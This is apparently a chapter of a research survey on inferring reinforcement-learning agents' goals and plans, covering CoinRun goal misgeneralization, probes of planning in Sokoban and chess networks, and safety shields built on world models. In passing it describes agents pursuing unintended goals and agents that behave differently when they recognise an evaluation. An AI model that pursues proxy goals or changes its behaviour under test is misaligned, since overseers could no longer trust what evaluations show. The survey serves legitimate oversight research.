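An agent's success rate alone may not be enough to show what it is pursuing. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels of the game *CoinRun* and tested it on 50,000 others with moved coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A simple program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often on the way. The trained agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and holes rather than from seeking the coin. In one level it jumped against the right wall indefinitely, with the coin in plain view behind it.

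Langosco and colleagues found similar behaviour in other games. An agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent was trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where it earned rewards by using keys to open chests. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It had learned to collect keys as a means to a reward, but it kept collecting them even though half were now useless.

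These agents used PPO, so they had a policy and a critic but no world model. The experiments show that a policy can learn the wrong aim from a correct reward, and the corridor example shows why adding an accurate world model would not reveal that aim.

More varied training helps. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly improved the CoinRun agent's behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to seek them anywhere. Changing the training objective can also help. Standard training maximises average reward, so a few levels that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one may count for little. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralization can survive training that approximately maximises average reward, but not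 training that minimises the agent's largest expected shortfall from the best achievable result. In small grid worlds, existing methods based on this idea were more robust, though they did not always find the minimum.

Armstrong and colleagues tried to resolve the ambiguity after training. Their proprietary method, ACE, used images from 50 levels with moved coins, without any rewards, to produce two candidate reward functions. One rewarded reaching the right end and the other rewarded reaching the coin. A person picked the second by comparing two pictures, and further training then raised the agent's success rate to 71.70%. An agent trained on the average of the two candidates, with no human choice, reached 65.42%.

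### What the policy's rollouts show

An engineer could try to read an agent's intentions by running its real policy forward in the world model, which is a good way to predict what the agent will do. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) tests forecasts of an agent's next five moves in Sokoban, counting a forecast as correct only if all five are right. For a MuZero agent, a predictor given the current state and action was right 40% of the time, and 87% of the time when also given the rollout that the agent's search had visited most.

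Two other agents did not use a world model to act, so Chung and colleagues trained one for each and ran the agent's policy in it. Forecasts based on these rollouts were even better than those based on the planners' own plans. But when the researchers made the world model inaccurate, for instance by shrinking it, action forecasts based on rollouts generally lost more accuracy than those based on plans. One likely reason is that a faulty model gives the policy distorted states unlike any in its training, so how it acts there is a poor guide to how it acts in the real game.

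The same study shows why good forecasts are not enough to identify intentions. The researchers painted a random empty tile blue and predicted whether the agent would step on it within five moves. The tile did not affect the reward, so any visit was a by-product of the agent's route. Rollouts in an accurate model still predicted these visits very well.

Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, turn forecasts of this kind into a score for intention. From recorded behaviour in the cooking game Overcooked, they estimate how likely the agent is to take each action in each situation and what follows. A person then proposes a desire d, such as delivering soup, defined by an action a_d and the situations in which it would fulfil the desire. The score in state s is the total probability of all the paths p that lead to its fulfilment:

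I_d(s) = Σ_p P(p) · P(a_d | last state of p)

If the score passes a threshold the person has set, the agent counts as intending to fulfil the desire. With the coin on square 10, both corridor agents would score 1 for reaching the coin and 1 for reaching the right-hand end. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues accept that attributing intentions this way may not be strictly correct, but they consider it useful in practice. It gives a person a testable forecast, though the forecast does not separate aims from side effects. The same limit applies to the videos some robot policies generate to predict their own future.

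### What the reward model and critic show

Another approach is to look for the agent's preferences in the parts that score outcomes, which in Dreamer are the reward predictor and the critic. These show what training favoured, but not necessarily what the actor now pursues, because neither runs when the agent acts.

Langosco and colleagues gave the critic of a CoinRun agent 950 images from various stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The critic rated positions near the end of the level much higher than others, and the coin made no discernible difference. The critic had therefore misgeneralized too, and it seemed to respond to the end wall, among other features.

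They then made the end wall permeable, so that the agent could walk through it. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an actor that shared the critic's preference would have stayed there or come back. Instead, the agent went through and kept going right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. The reward and the two networks had come to favour three different things:

| Part | What it favoured |
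|---|---|
| Reward in training | touching the coin |
| Critic | being at the end wall |
| Actor | moving right, even beyond the wall |

In the ordinary training levels, all three favoured the same behaviour. An engineer who inferred this agent's aim from its critic would have been wrong, even though the critic had helped to train the actor. This evidence comes from one kind of agent in one game. Reading the critic should be more informative when the agent uses it to choose actions, as MuZero does in its search. A Dreamer-style reward predictor trained only on levels with the coin next to the end wall might also have learned to predict reward from the wall.

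### Recording what the agent expects as it learns

In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) propose recording the outcomes an agent expects during learning, arguing that it may be impossible to recover them afterwards. Their theorem states that if a decision problem has more than one optimal policy, no one can reliably work out which future the agent expects from its values after training.

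They prove it with a small counterexample. An agent makes two moves, each up or down, and receives a reward at the end:

| First move | Second move | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| up | up | 2 |
| up | down | 1 |
| down | up | 1 |
| down | down | 2 |

Without discounting, the starting position is worth 2 to an agent that plays well, whether it expects to go up twice or down twice.

The example proves less than the theorem's wording suggests. Someone with every move's value and an accurate world model could follow the best move from each position to the end. After a first move up, for instance, going up again is worth 2 and going down is worth 1. Only the tie at the start remains ambiguous, and the policy has to break it. However, that path shows what would happen now, while the agent's values may come from old or unrepresentative experience that the finished values don't record.

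Yau and colleagues keep such a record for Q-learning, a method that stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from each action a in each state s. After each step to a new state s′, it makes the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a*) − Q(s, a)]

where α is the learning rate and a* is the action with the highest estimate in s′. Alongside each value, their method stores a *belief map* H(s, a), which gives the discounted number of times the agent can expect to visit every state and take every action from then on. Its update has the same form:

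H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α[1_{s,a} + γH(s′, a*) − H(s, a)]

Here 1_{s,a} is a table with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. If H and Q both start at zero, the expected visits, each multiplied by its reward, always add up to exactly Q(s, a). The sum and Q(s, a) are both zero at the start, and every update changes them in the same way.

In the counterexample, the map for a first move up contains one visit to "up from the start" and one to "up from the upper position", which earn rewards of 0 and 2. The map for a first move down contains two different visits, which also earn 0 and 2. The two first moves have equal values, but the maps show which path produces each value.

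Belief maps can also explain bad decisions. Yau and colleagues trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of past experience, and it stopped drawing cards too early. Its belief map showed that it did this because it overestimated how often another card would take it over 21. Simulating the real game would not reveal this overestimate.

The exact match between the map and the values holds only for tables that start at zero. Deep networks start from random weights, so the proof fails at its first step, and Yau and colleagues warn that the method could then attribute the wrong intention to an agent. They still obtained informative maps from deep networks in small tasks, but the method works best when there are few enough states to display. It also has to run during training, so it cannot explain an agent already trained without it.

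A more basic limit on reading intention from a belief map is that it records every visit the agent expects, including side effects, although Yau and colleagues call the outcomes in it "intended". Multiplying the map by the rewards shows which visits contributed to the value, which would separate Bob's payment from the burnt car. It would not separate the coin from the end of the corridor, because the agent always reached both on the same square. In an agent with a separate actor, the map would explain the critic's values, which in CoinRun were a poor guide to the actor's aim.

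### Moving the coin inside the model

An engineer with an accurate world model can choose where the rollouts begin, which is a reason for optimism about reading an agent's intentions. The engineer could distinguish the two corridor agents by putting the coin on square 2 in the model and running each policy there, without changing the real corridor. A third agent that headed for the end wall would still look just like the one that always goes right, but a rollout with an end wall that agents can pass through would distinguish those two.

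Ward and colleagues give a version of their definition that supports this approach. An outcome counts as intended if the agent changes its behaviour once someone guarantees the outcome. They prove that this agrees with the original definition when the agent behaves optimally under every such change and departs from its default behaviour only to gain utility. They consider what the CoinRun agent does when the coin is right in front of it. The usual agent still runs to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent with more varied training takes the coin and stops heading for the end, so it did intend to get the coin.

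Tests from altered starts can also reveal aims that hold beyond the tests themselves. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find an object of a certain shape and colour in a maze. Most of them trained on one object and then on another. The researchers then tested each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs from a set of 24, and recorded which one it reached first. They gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the agent's choices as

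P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the rest. Training had not required the agents to be this consistent. Brown and Young also found that goals from the first stage of training persisted after the second, and they could predict much of an agent's behaviour with new objects from its training history alone. An engineer may therefore learn more about an agent's aims from a record of its training than from its world model.

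All these tests used the real games and mazes. A learned model trained only on levels with the coin at the right-hand end might blur a coin on the left or omit it, and the policy's reaction would then reveal little about its goal. The engineer also has to think of a change that separates the possible explanations. Moving the coin cannot distinguish a policy that runs right from one that runs to the wall, and there may be other explanations that nobody has thought to test.

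A change can also affect more than the outcome. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. It refused when the user added a sentence that named the explosive in English and said they already knew how to make it. Read literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make the explosive. But the added sentence may have made GPT-4 recognise what the text was about, or shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. Agents that can recognise a test are also harder to assess. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a limited number of observations may not be enough to identify the objective of an agent that behaves differently under evaluation.

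For an amortized policy, the answer can also depend on how long the agent has to adapt. In the locked-door example, testing the agent's intentions with its policy frozen could give a different result from testing them while it continues to learn.

### Limits on prediction from behaviour

In the corridor, the observer knows the agent's world model but not its goal. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study the reverse case, where the observer knows the goal but not the model. They assume that the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility according to its own model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the training environment. Even under these assumptions, the agent's behaviour in training may not determine what it will do in other environments.

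In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. The AI has learned exactly how often each treatment works. Doctors now want to use it for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that fit all the training data equally well but differ on these new patients. The success rates follow from their equations:

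| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training patients, both models | 40% | 60% |
| New patients, first model | 20% | 80% |
| New patients, second model | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first model would choose treatment 1 for the new patients, while an AI with the second would choose treatment 0. An observer can work out from the training data only that the AI's estimate of treatment 1's advantage lies between −40 and +80 percentage points. Since that range includes both positive and negative values, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

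Bellot and colleagues derive such limits for a wide class of problems. Prediction is easier if the new condition was common in training, or if the observer also has data from other environments. If the observer knows only that something will change, but not how, past behaviour cannot rule out any action. Uncertainty about the goal widens the limits further. If the AI pursues a proxy that indicates health in at least 90% of the cases where the real measure does, the lower limit on treatment 1's advantage falls from −40 points to −64. If the observer knows of no link between the proxy and the real measure, past behaviour gives no information about which treatment the AI will choose.

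These limits strengthen the case for readable world models. An engineer who could read the medical AI's model would know which treatment it favours for the new patients, as long as the AI actually chooses by maximising a known goal in that model. The engineer could also answer some questions close to intention. Bellot and colleagues describe an AI as intending to be fair if, in its own model, changing a person's group would not change the expected result. They prove that behaviour in the training environment can never show whether an AI meets this definition, but the engineer could check by reading the model, because the answer depends only on the model.

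*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) treats beliefs, goals and behaviour as three parts of one explanation. If an observer sees only behaviour, many combinations of beliefs and goals will fit it. Methods that infer both have to assume something about how they are connected. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), for instance, infers where a simulated agent is heading, and why, by assuming that it takes a nearly shortest path to its goal. Even with this assumption, the early part of a path fits several explanations.

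A readable world model can show what an agent believes, which helps to distinguish a mistake from a different aim. Suppose an agent in the corridor goes right when the coin is on the left. If its model places the coin on the right, the agent may be seeking the coin and be wrong about where it is. A mistaken belief about the coin's location can't explain the move if the model places the coin correctly. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) similarly judges an agent's behaviour against the agent's own beliefs as well as the facts. But beliefs in the world model can explain an action only if the policy uses them. An amortized policy may ignore the coin's position even though its latent state contains it, and checking this requires examining the policy network itself.

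## Can a plan be found inside the policy network?

An amortized policy might be a store of reflexes, each linking a kind of situation to an action that worked in training. But training could also teach the network to look ahead within its own layers. In that case, the policy's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a situation) would be the best guide to what the agent is about to do, and an engineer who read only the separate world model would miss the plan. Researchers have found plans of this kind in networks that play Sokoban and chess, but the evidence about Dreamer is much weaker.

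### Probes and interventions

A *linear probe* is the simplest of the probes introduced earlier, and researchers can train one on a policy as well as on a world model. Suppose an engineer records the activations g of the vacuum cleaner's policy at thousands of moments, and labels each moment with the next door the robot went through. The probe gives each door k a score

l_k = w_k · g

and predicts the door with the highest score. Training sets the weights w_k. If the probe also predicts well on new recordings, the activations contain information about the coming door in a simple form.

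This does not yet show that the robot planned its route. The door might be obvious from the camera image, or the probe might have learned to compute the answer itself. Researchers therefore train the same kind of probe on the raw observation, or on a network with random weights, and check how much less accurate it is.

Even a good probe doesn't show whether the policy uses the information. To find out, researchers change the activations while the network is running and watch what the agent does. They can add the weights w_k to the activations to push them towards answer k, set some activations to zero (*ablation*), or copy in activations from a different situation (*activation patching*).

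### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Bush, Chung and colleagues, in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used these tools on an agent that has no world model. The agent, DRC, plays a version of Sokoban in which it must push four boxes onto four targets on an 8×8 board. It cannot pull, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. DRC has three recurrent layers and makes three passes through them, called *ticks*, before each move. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the board, so the researchers could look for a plan square by square.

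By their definition, an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. The researchers began by probing for two concepts: the direction from which the agent will next step onto a given square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Each concept can take the value up, down, left, right or never. The value depends on what the agent does later, so the researchers could label the squares only after an episode had ended.

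Probes that used only the 32 numbers for one square predicted both concepts far better than probes that used the raw board. Adding the numbers for the eight neighbouring squares improved the predictions very little, so the network seems to store each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

The predictions for all the squares formed a map of arrows. The arrows usually traced connected routes from boxes to targets, although some routes had a gap. From tick to tick, several routes grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. This resembles *bidirectional search*, a standard method that works from both ends of a problem until the two halves meet. In some levels, the map first showed a direct but impassable route and then replaced it with a longer one that worked.

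These observations about search and evaluation come from selected examples, but the researchers also averaged results over 1,000 episodes. They held the agent still for the first five steps of each episode, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the map became steadily more accurate at predicting the agent's later moves.

To test whether the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box to its target by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers added the probe's "never" vector to squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

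| Layer edited | Agent walked the long path | Same edit with random vectors | Agent pushed the box the long way | Same edit with random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results with random vectors varied widely between sets, but the probe vectors were more successful in every comparison. In the examples the researchers show, the edit also changed the rest of the map, so the agent appeared to form a new plan around it. The timing of changes during training supports the same conclusion. Over the first 50 million training steps, the agent began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once probes could read its plans well.

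### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that they could read another DRC network's plan without probes. Each layer of the network has 32 numbers for every square of the board, and a *channel* is one of those numbers across all the squares. In 59 of the network's 96 channels, which the researchers call *path channels*, a high value at a square means that a box or the agent will move from there in a particular direction.

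When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the path channels had carried over from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%. Editing the channels for box movement made the agent switch to a chosen action 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for edits based on probes. For agent movement, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. They attribute the difference to probes also picking up channels that merely correlate with the plan.

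The network's weights show how it builds a route:

1. Weights that process the picture of the board activate path channels next to the boxes, the targets and the agent.
2. Other weights, the *plan extension kernels*, lengthen each path square by square. They favour continuing straight on over turning.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same kernels pass these back along the path, which erases its last steps and lets another route form.
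4. If two routes compete for the same box, the one with the higher activation suppresses the other.

The kernels encode where a push will take a box, so the network has learned part of a world model without being trained to predict. Knowing this mechanism also let the researchers adapt the agent, which had trained only on 10×10 boards, to a larger one. Strengthening the kernels by a factor of 1.4 helped it keep longer paths intact and solve a 40×40 level. The researchers found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four other networks that they trained independently.

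Taufeeque and colleagues describe the agent as a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that pursues goals through its own reasoning. They also found a small difference between its internal goal and its reward. The agent loses 0.1 reward for each step, but the path channels do not represent the length of a route. It usually takes the shorter route because that route connects a box to a target sooner. The researchers exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two routes, which an engineer who knew only the reward would not have predicted.

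### Look-ahead in a chess network

DRC can refine a plan over several ticks, but the policy network of the chess program Leela makes a single pass through 15 layers. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for signs that the network takes future moves into account within that pass. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solves and a weaker network does not, because these are more likely to require looking ahead. Below, move 1 is Leela's, move 2 is the opponent's reply, and move 3 is Leela's next move.

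The network keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues altered each puzzle slightly so that the best move changed, then copied the activations for one square from the altered position into a run on the original. In layer 10, doing this for the square where Leela's piece would land on move 3, its next turn after the first move, reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. That would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Among squares with no obvious reason to matter, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged 0.55.

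The researchers also found that one of the network's *attention heads*, which pass information between squares, carries information from a later move to an earlier one. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, cutting only this head's link from the landing square of move 3 to that of move 1 lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Cutting the head's other 4,095 links together had a much smaller effect. A probe could predict where move 3 would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

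Jenner and colleagues do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position, and they did not test whether it compares different lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined whether it makes such comparisons, using 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good first moves. Disturbing the landing square of move 3 in one line often made the network more likely to start the other, which suggests it considers both lines. Cruz also found traces of moves 5 and 7, though probes read move 7 with low accuracy.

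But the look-ahead depends heavily on the pattern of moves. The attention head Jenner and colleagues identified matters most when the opponent replies on the square where Leela's piece has just landed, as in a sacrifice, and much less in other patterns. It also matters more when checkmate is near. Cruz concludes that these experiments cannot settle whether the network truly plans or has learned sophisticated pattern matching.

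The network can find a plan and still not act on it. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the tests on puzzles that Leela's network solves in an intermediate layer but gets wrong in its final output, and still found signs of look-ahead. A probe predicted move 3 with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solves. In the mate-in-two example described earlier, cutting the same attention link lowered the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%, so look-ahead was supporting the move that the network rejected.

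The late layers increasingly favour safe play. To test whether this causes the rejection, the researchers changed the activations shortly before the output so that the network gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the puzzles. On a general set of puzzles, the same kind of change raised the success rate from 88.6% to 92.4%, although the network failed some puzzles it had previously solved. An engineer who read the look-ahead in the original network and assumed it determined the move would have predicted the wrong move.

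### A world model implied by competence

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct how its environment works, so there is no need to look inside the network.

The agent in the theorem receives a goal and its history, and returns an action. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then the dock, or a choice between such sequences. Its depth n is the number of subgoals in the sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, where δ is the agent's maximum failure rate. The environment must have a finite number of states, all visible to the agent and all reachable from one another, and its rules must not change.

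The proof recovers the model by offering the agent either-or goals. Suppose an engineer wants to know how likely the vacuum cleaner is to get over the edge of a thick rug on one attempt. The engineer asks the robot to make ten attempts and lets it choose between two goals, succeeding at most r times or more than r times. The goals are set up so that the robot's action reveals its choice. If the true probability is 0.7, a perfect agent chooses "more than r" when r is 6 or less and switches to "at most r" when r reaches 7. The engineer can infer from that switch that the probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 attempts and a switch at 70, the range narrows to between 0.694 and 0.704.

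An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, so its choices reveal less. If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the recovered one, the theorem guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For a transition with a probability of 0.7, the largest possible errors are:

| Goal depth | Failure rate 0 | Failure rate 50% | Failure rate 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
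| 100 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Even an agent that often fails must therefore encode an accurate model if the guarantee covers very deep goals. The bound is loose for nearly perfect agents, whose error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. It is also weak for rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, the estimate derived from a perfect agent with goals of depth 100 could be off by 0.0045, more than four times the true value.

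The theorem does not apply to short-sighted agents. If every goal has to come true immediately after the first action, the agent needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely that action is to succeed. Richens and colleagues construct an agent that is optimal for all such goals whatever the transition probabilities are, so its choices give no information about them.

The method was also tested on agents that break the theorem's assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every trained agent failed completely at some goals. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

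The theorem does not show that the agent uses the model, because it treats the policy as a mapping from goals and histories to actions, however the network computes it. A table listing the right action for every case would satisfy the theorem without predicting anything, so the theorem cannot distinguish an agent that plans from one that looks up stored actions.

The theorem also does not show that anyone could read the model in the network's activations. The engineer gets a readable result because the questions are about states the engineer has already defined. Asking about every transition in a realistic environment would be a huge task. The recovered model also does not have to match the agent's explicit world model, because it approximates the true environment, whereas the explicit model may contain errors that do not affect the policy. A Dreamer agent trained on one task does not take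 goals as an input, so the theorem does not apply to it.

### What researchers have found inside Dreamer

*Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* (Sobotka, 2025) examines how DreamerV3 stores and uses memories. Small parts of the network, called *circuits*, were enough to control the agent's goal-directed behaviour. Some kept full task performance with as little as 0.16% of the original parameters. The circuits appeared early in training, and removing everything else from the network could improve an agent that had not finished training. Edits to these circuits changed the agent's behaviour as intended 90% of the time on average.

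These circuits concern what the agent remembers, and the results do not show that it represents its future actions. A small circuit that turns a remembered fact into an action is consistent with a reflex, but its size alone does not rule out look-ahead.

*The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* separates the world model from the actor in a Dreamer-type agent more directly. In its experiments, agents learned several tasks in sequence while keeping all their old experience. The world model could still predict the rewards of the earlier tasks, but the actor no longer performed them. The skill had evidently been in the actor's weights, and it was lost even though the world model was intact. Each experiment had three training runs, and the results do not show whether the lost skill involved planning.

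In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang found that linear probes could read object positions and scores from two world models of Atari games. This makes those models easier to interpret, but it does not show what a policy does with the information.

The Sokoban results may also not carry over to Dreamer because the two agents are built differently. DRC keeps its plan in recurrent layers that reinforcement learning trained along with the rest of the policy. Dreamer's recurrent memory belongs to the world model, which stays fixed while the actor learns, so the actor would have to work out most of any plan afresh at every step, in a single pass. A single pass can be enough for some look-ahead, at least in Leela's large chess network.

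### Telling a planner from a store of reflexes

The Sokoban and chess results make the two pictures look less opposed. Each plan extension kernel is a fixed rule that responds to what is nearby, much like a reflex, but applying these rules repeatedly produces a route across the board. Leela's look-ahead is strong in some patterns and barely detectable in others, as one would expect from a network that combines many learned shortcuts with some calculation. The useful question about a given agent is therefore how far ahead it looks, in which situations, and how much this affects its actions.

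A probe on the policy's activations can provide the first evidence of a plan. A policy that only reacts has little need to represent actions beyond the next one. If a policy's activations predict distant actions much better than its input does, the policy is probably computing something about the future. Comparing against the input is especially important for Dreamer, because its actor receives a latent state that was already trained to support predictions as part of the world model. A probe on the actor might only read information that was already in that state.

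Editing a later step gives stronger evidence. Suppose the vacuum cleaner's policy represents a route through the hall, the kitchen and the study. If an engineer changes only the part that represents the study and the robot immediately leaves the hall by a different door, its current action depends on a future step. Jenner and colleagues ran this kind of test when they patched move 3. The edit should also produce a sensible new route, because an edit that merely disrupts the network can change the action too.

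New situations can also test whether a policy plans. Bush and colleagues give examples of DRC revising its plan when walls appeared or disappeared during a level. A policy could have learned separate reactions to many layouts, so this evidence of planning is more convincing when the internal plan changes before the agent's behaviour does. Giving the agent extra thinking time is a useful test if it computes over repeated ticks, but not if it acts after a single pass.

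A failure to find a plan is weaker evidence than a success. The network may represent its plan in a form that a linear probe cannot detect, or the researchers may have probed for the wrong concepts. In the Sokoban work, researchers had a good idea of what to look for, and the network's layout matched the board. Looking ahead is also unusually useful in both Sokoban and chess. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game and in a more conventional network, but leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

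A hidden planner would rely on whatever model of the world its own weights encode, so the explicit world model would still be no better a guide to the agent's intentions. In the locked-door example, the planner could still work out a route through the left door after the engineer had corrected the explicit model. An engineer who could read that route would at least know where the agent was heading and which mistaken belief led it to go that way. The engineer would still need tests like moving the coin to tell which outcomes along the route were aims and which were side effects.

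## How can a readable world model be used to check a learned policy?

Looking for a plan inside a policy network takes probes, interventions and a good guess about what to look for. With a readable world model, an engineer can instead simulate what the policy's actions would lead to. Four designs do this in different ways:

| Design | What an engineer can learn | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
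| Plan every step in a readable model, with no policy network | which futures the agent compared and how it scored them | heavy computation at every step | the model is wrong, or too simple for the task |
| Simulate each action the policy proposes before carrying it out | whether the model predicts harm, and what kind | several rollouts per action | the model misses the harm |
| Plan only when a warning sign appears | when events stopped matching the prediction | a light check during execution | harm that unfolds as predicted raises no alarm |
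| Verify the policy's consequences against a written specification | an upper limit on the probability of the specified harms | a cautious model, a formal specification and a proof | the model or the specification leaves something out |

### Planning every step in a readable model

An agent without a policy network, such as the video-game agent in *AXIOM*, cannot have a policy that bypasses its world model. The *AXIOM* agent represents each object by variables such as position, colour and shape. It uses a set of simple motions, such as falling or bouncing, to predict where each object will go, and another component learns what happens when objects meet.

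Before each action, the agent simulates up to 512 action sequences, each 32 steps deep, and runs each three times, for a total of up to 49,152 one-step predictions. A sequence's score is its predicted reward plus a tenth of the information it is expected to provide.

An engineer can easily follow the chosen sequence as coloured objects moving across a screen, though no one could read all those predictions. The engineer can also see how much of the sequence's score came from reward and how much from information. In some games, the agent earned more points without the information term, which can lead it into informative situations where it loses points. By reading both parts of the score, the engineer could tell such a detour from a mistaken prediction.

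The researchers gave the agent 10,000 steps in each of ten games and compared it with DreamerV3 and with BBF, which learns from little experience without a world model. The agent had the highest average score in six games, including Hunt, where it scored 206 compared with 6 for DreamerV3 and 4 for BBF. It tied with the better of the other two agents in two games and did worse than both of them in Cross and Drive, although the paper's text describes it as better or on par in every game.

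Readable variables also made one fault easy to repair. Halfway through a game, the researchers changed the colour of every object. The agent took them for new kinds of object and had to relearn how they moved. When the researchers had the agent recognise objects by shape alone in advance of the change, its performance recovered. Dreamer's latent state has no variable labelled "colour" that an engineer could switch off.

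The drawback is that, unlike Dreamer, this agent must compute rollouts on every move. Planning takes between 252 and 534 milliseconds per step, depending on the number of sequences, while updating the model takes 18. The researchers also built in the agent's assumptions about objects by hand, and they leave more complex games such as Minecraft to future work.

Two newer systems write the world model as a program. *OPINE-World* (2026) uses Python code to predict the results of actions and the rewards, and a planner runs this code to solve the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3. It also keeps a plain-language list of possible goals and open questions. *Mind-Studio* (2026) gives a language model a table of the objects' predicted states after each possible action. The language model then chooses the action, so the table shows what information it had but not how it used it. Qian and colleagues found that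 language models often discount such previews.

### Simulating a proposal before carrying it out

A *shield* leaves the policy in place and overrides actions that look dangerous. He, León and Belardinelli (2021), in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, built one for Dreamer. They added a network to the world model that predicts whether a latent state breaks a written safety rule, such as "never enter a red square". When the policy proposes an action, the shield works as follows:

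1. It simulates the action in the world model, then lets the policy choose the next few actions, with some noise added.
2. It repeats this several times and counts the rollouts that contain a predicted violation.
3. If the share of such rollouts is above a threshold, it tries the other actions until one passes. If none does, the agent acts at random.

With 20 rollouts and a threshold of 0.15, the shield blocks an action if at least four rollouts are bad. Suppose the model is perfect and an action has a 30% chance of causing a violation. The shield would block it 89% of the time. If the risk were a more moderate 10%, the shield would block it only 13% of the time.

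The researchers tested the shield in grids with unsafe squares and in a task where a car must stop close to the edge of a cliff. They compared it with a shield that uses the true simulator. These are the average violations per test episode:

| Test | No shield | Shield with learned model | Shield with true simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same grid every time | 2.25 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Newly generated grids | 33.7 | 4.50 | 0 |
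| Cliff, with controls that often stick | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

In the grids, the agent with the learned shield also earned more reward than the agent without one. Part of the benefit may come from a better policy, because the policy receives a penalty during training whenever the shield intervenes and so learns to avoid the actions the shield would block. The results do not show how many violations the shield itself prevented at test time.

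The agent also had to break the rule in training to learn what a violation looks like. It did so 1,262 times on the fixed grid, compared with 2,306 without a shield. The researchers kept the shield off at first because an untrained world model might label every state unsafe and stop the agent from exploring.

When the shield blocks an action, an engineer can decode the rollouts behind the decision and see the predicted accident. When it allows an action, the engineer learns only that few rollouts contained a violation. In either case, the rollouts don't show why the policy proposed the action.

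Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, use the simulation to choose the action as well as to check it. Their agent receives a cost for harms such as collisions, separate from its reward. At every step it simulates many action sequences, some drawn at random and some suggested by a policy that learned only from reward. The planner scales up each sequence's predicted cost to a whole episode:

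estimated episode cost = (predicted cost over H steps / H) × L

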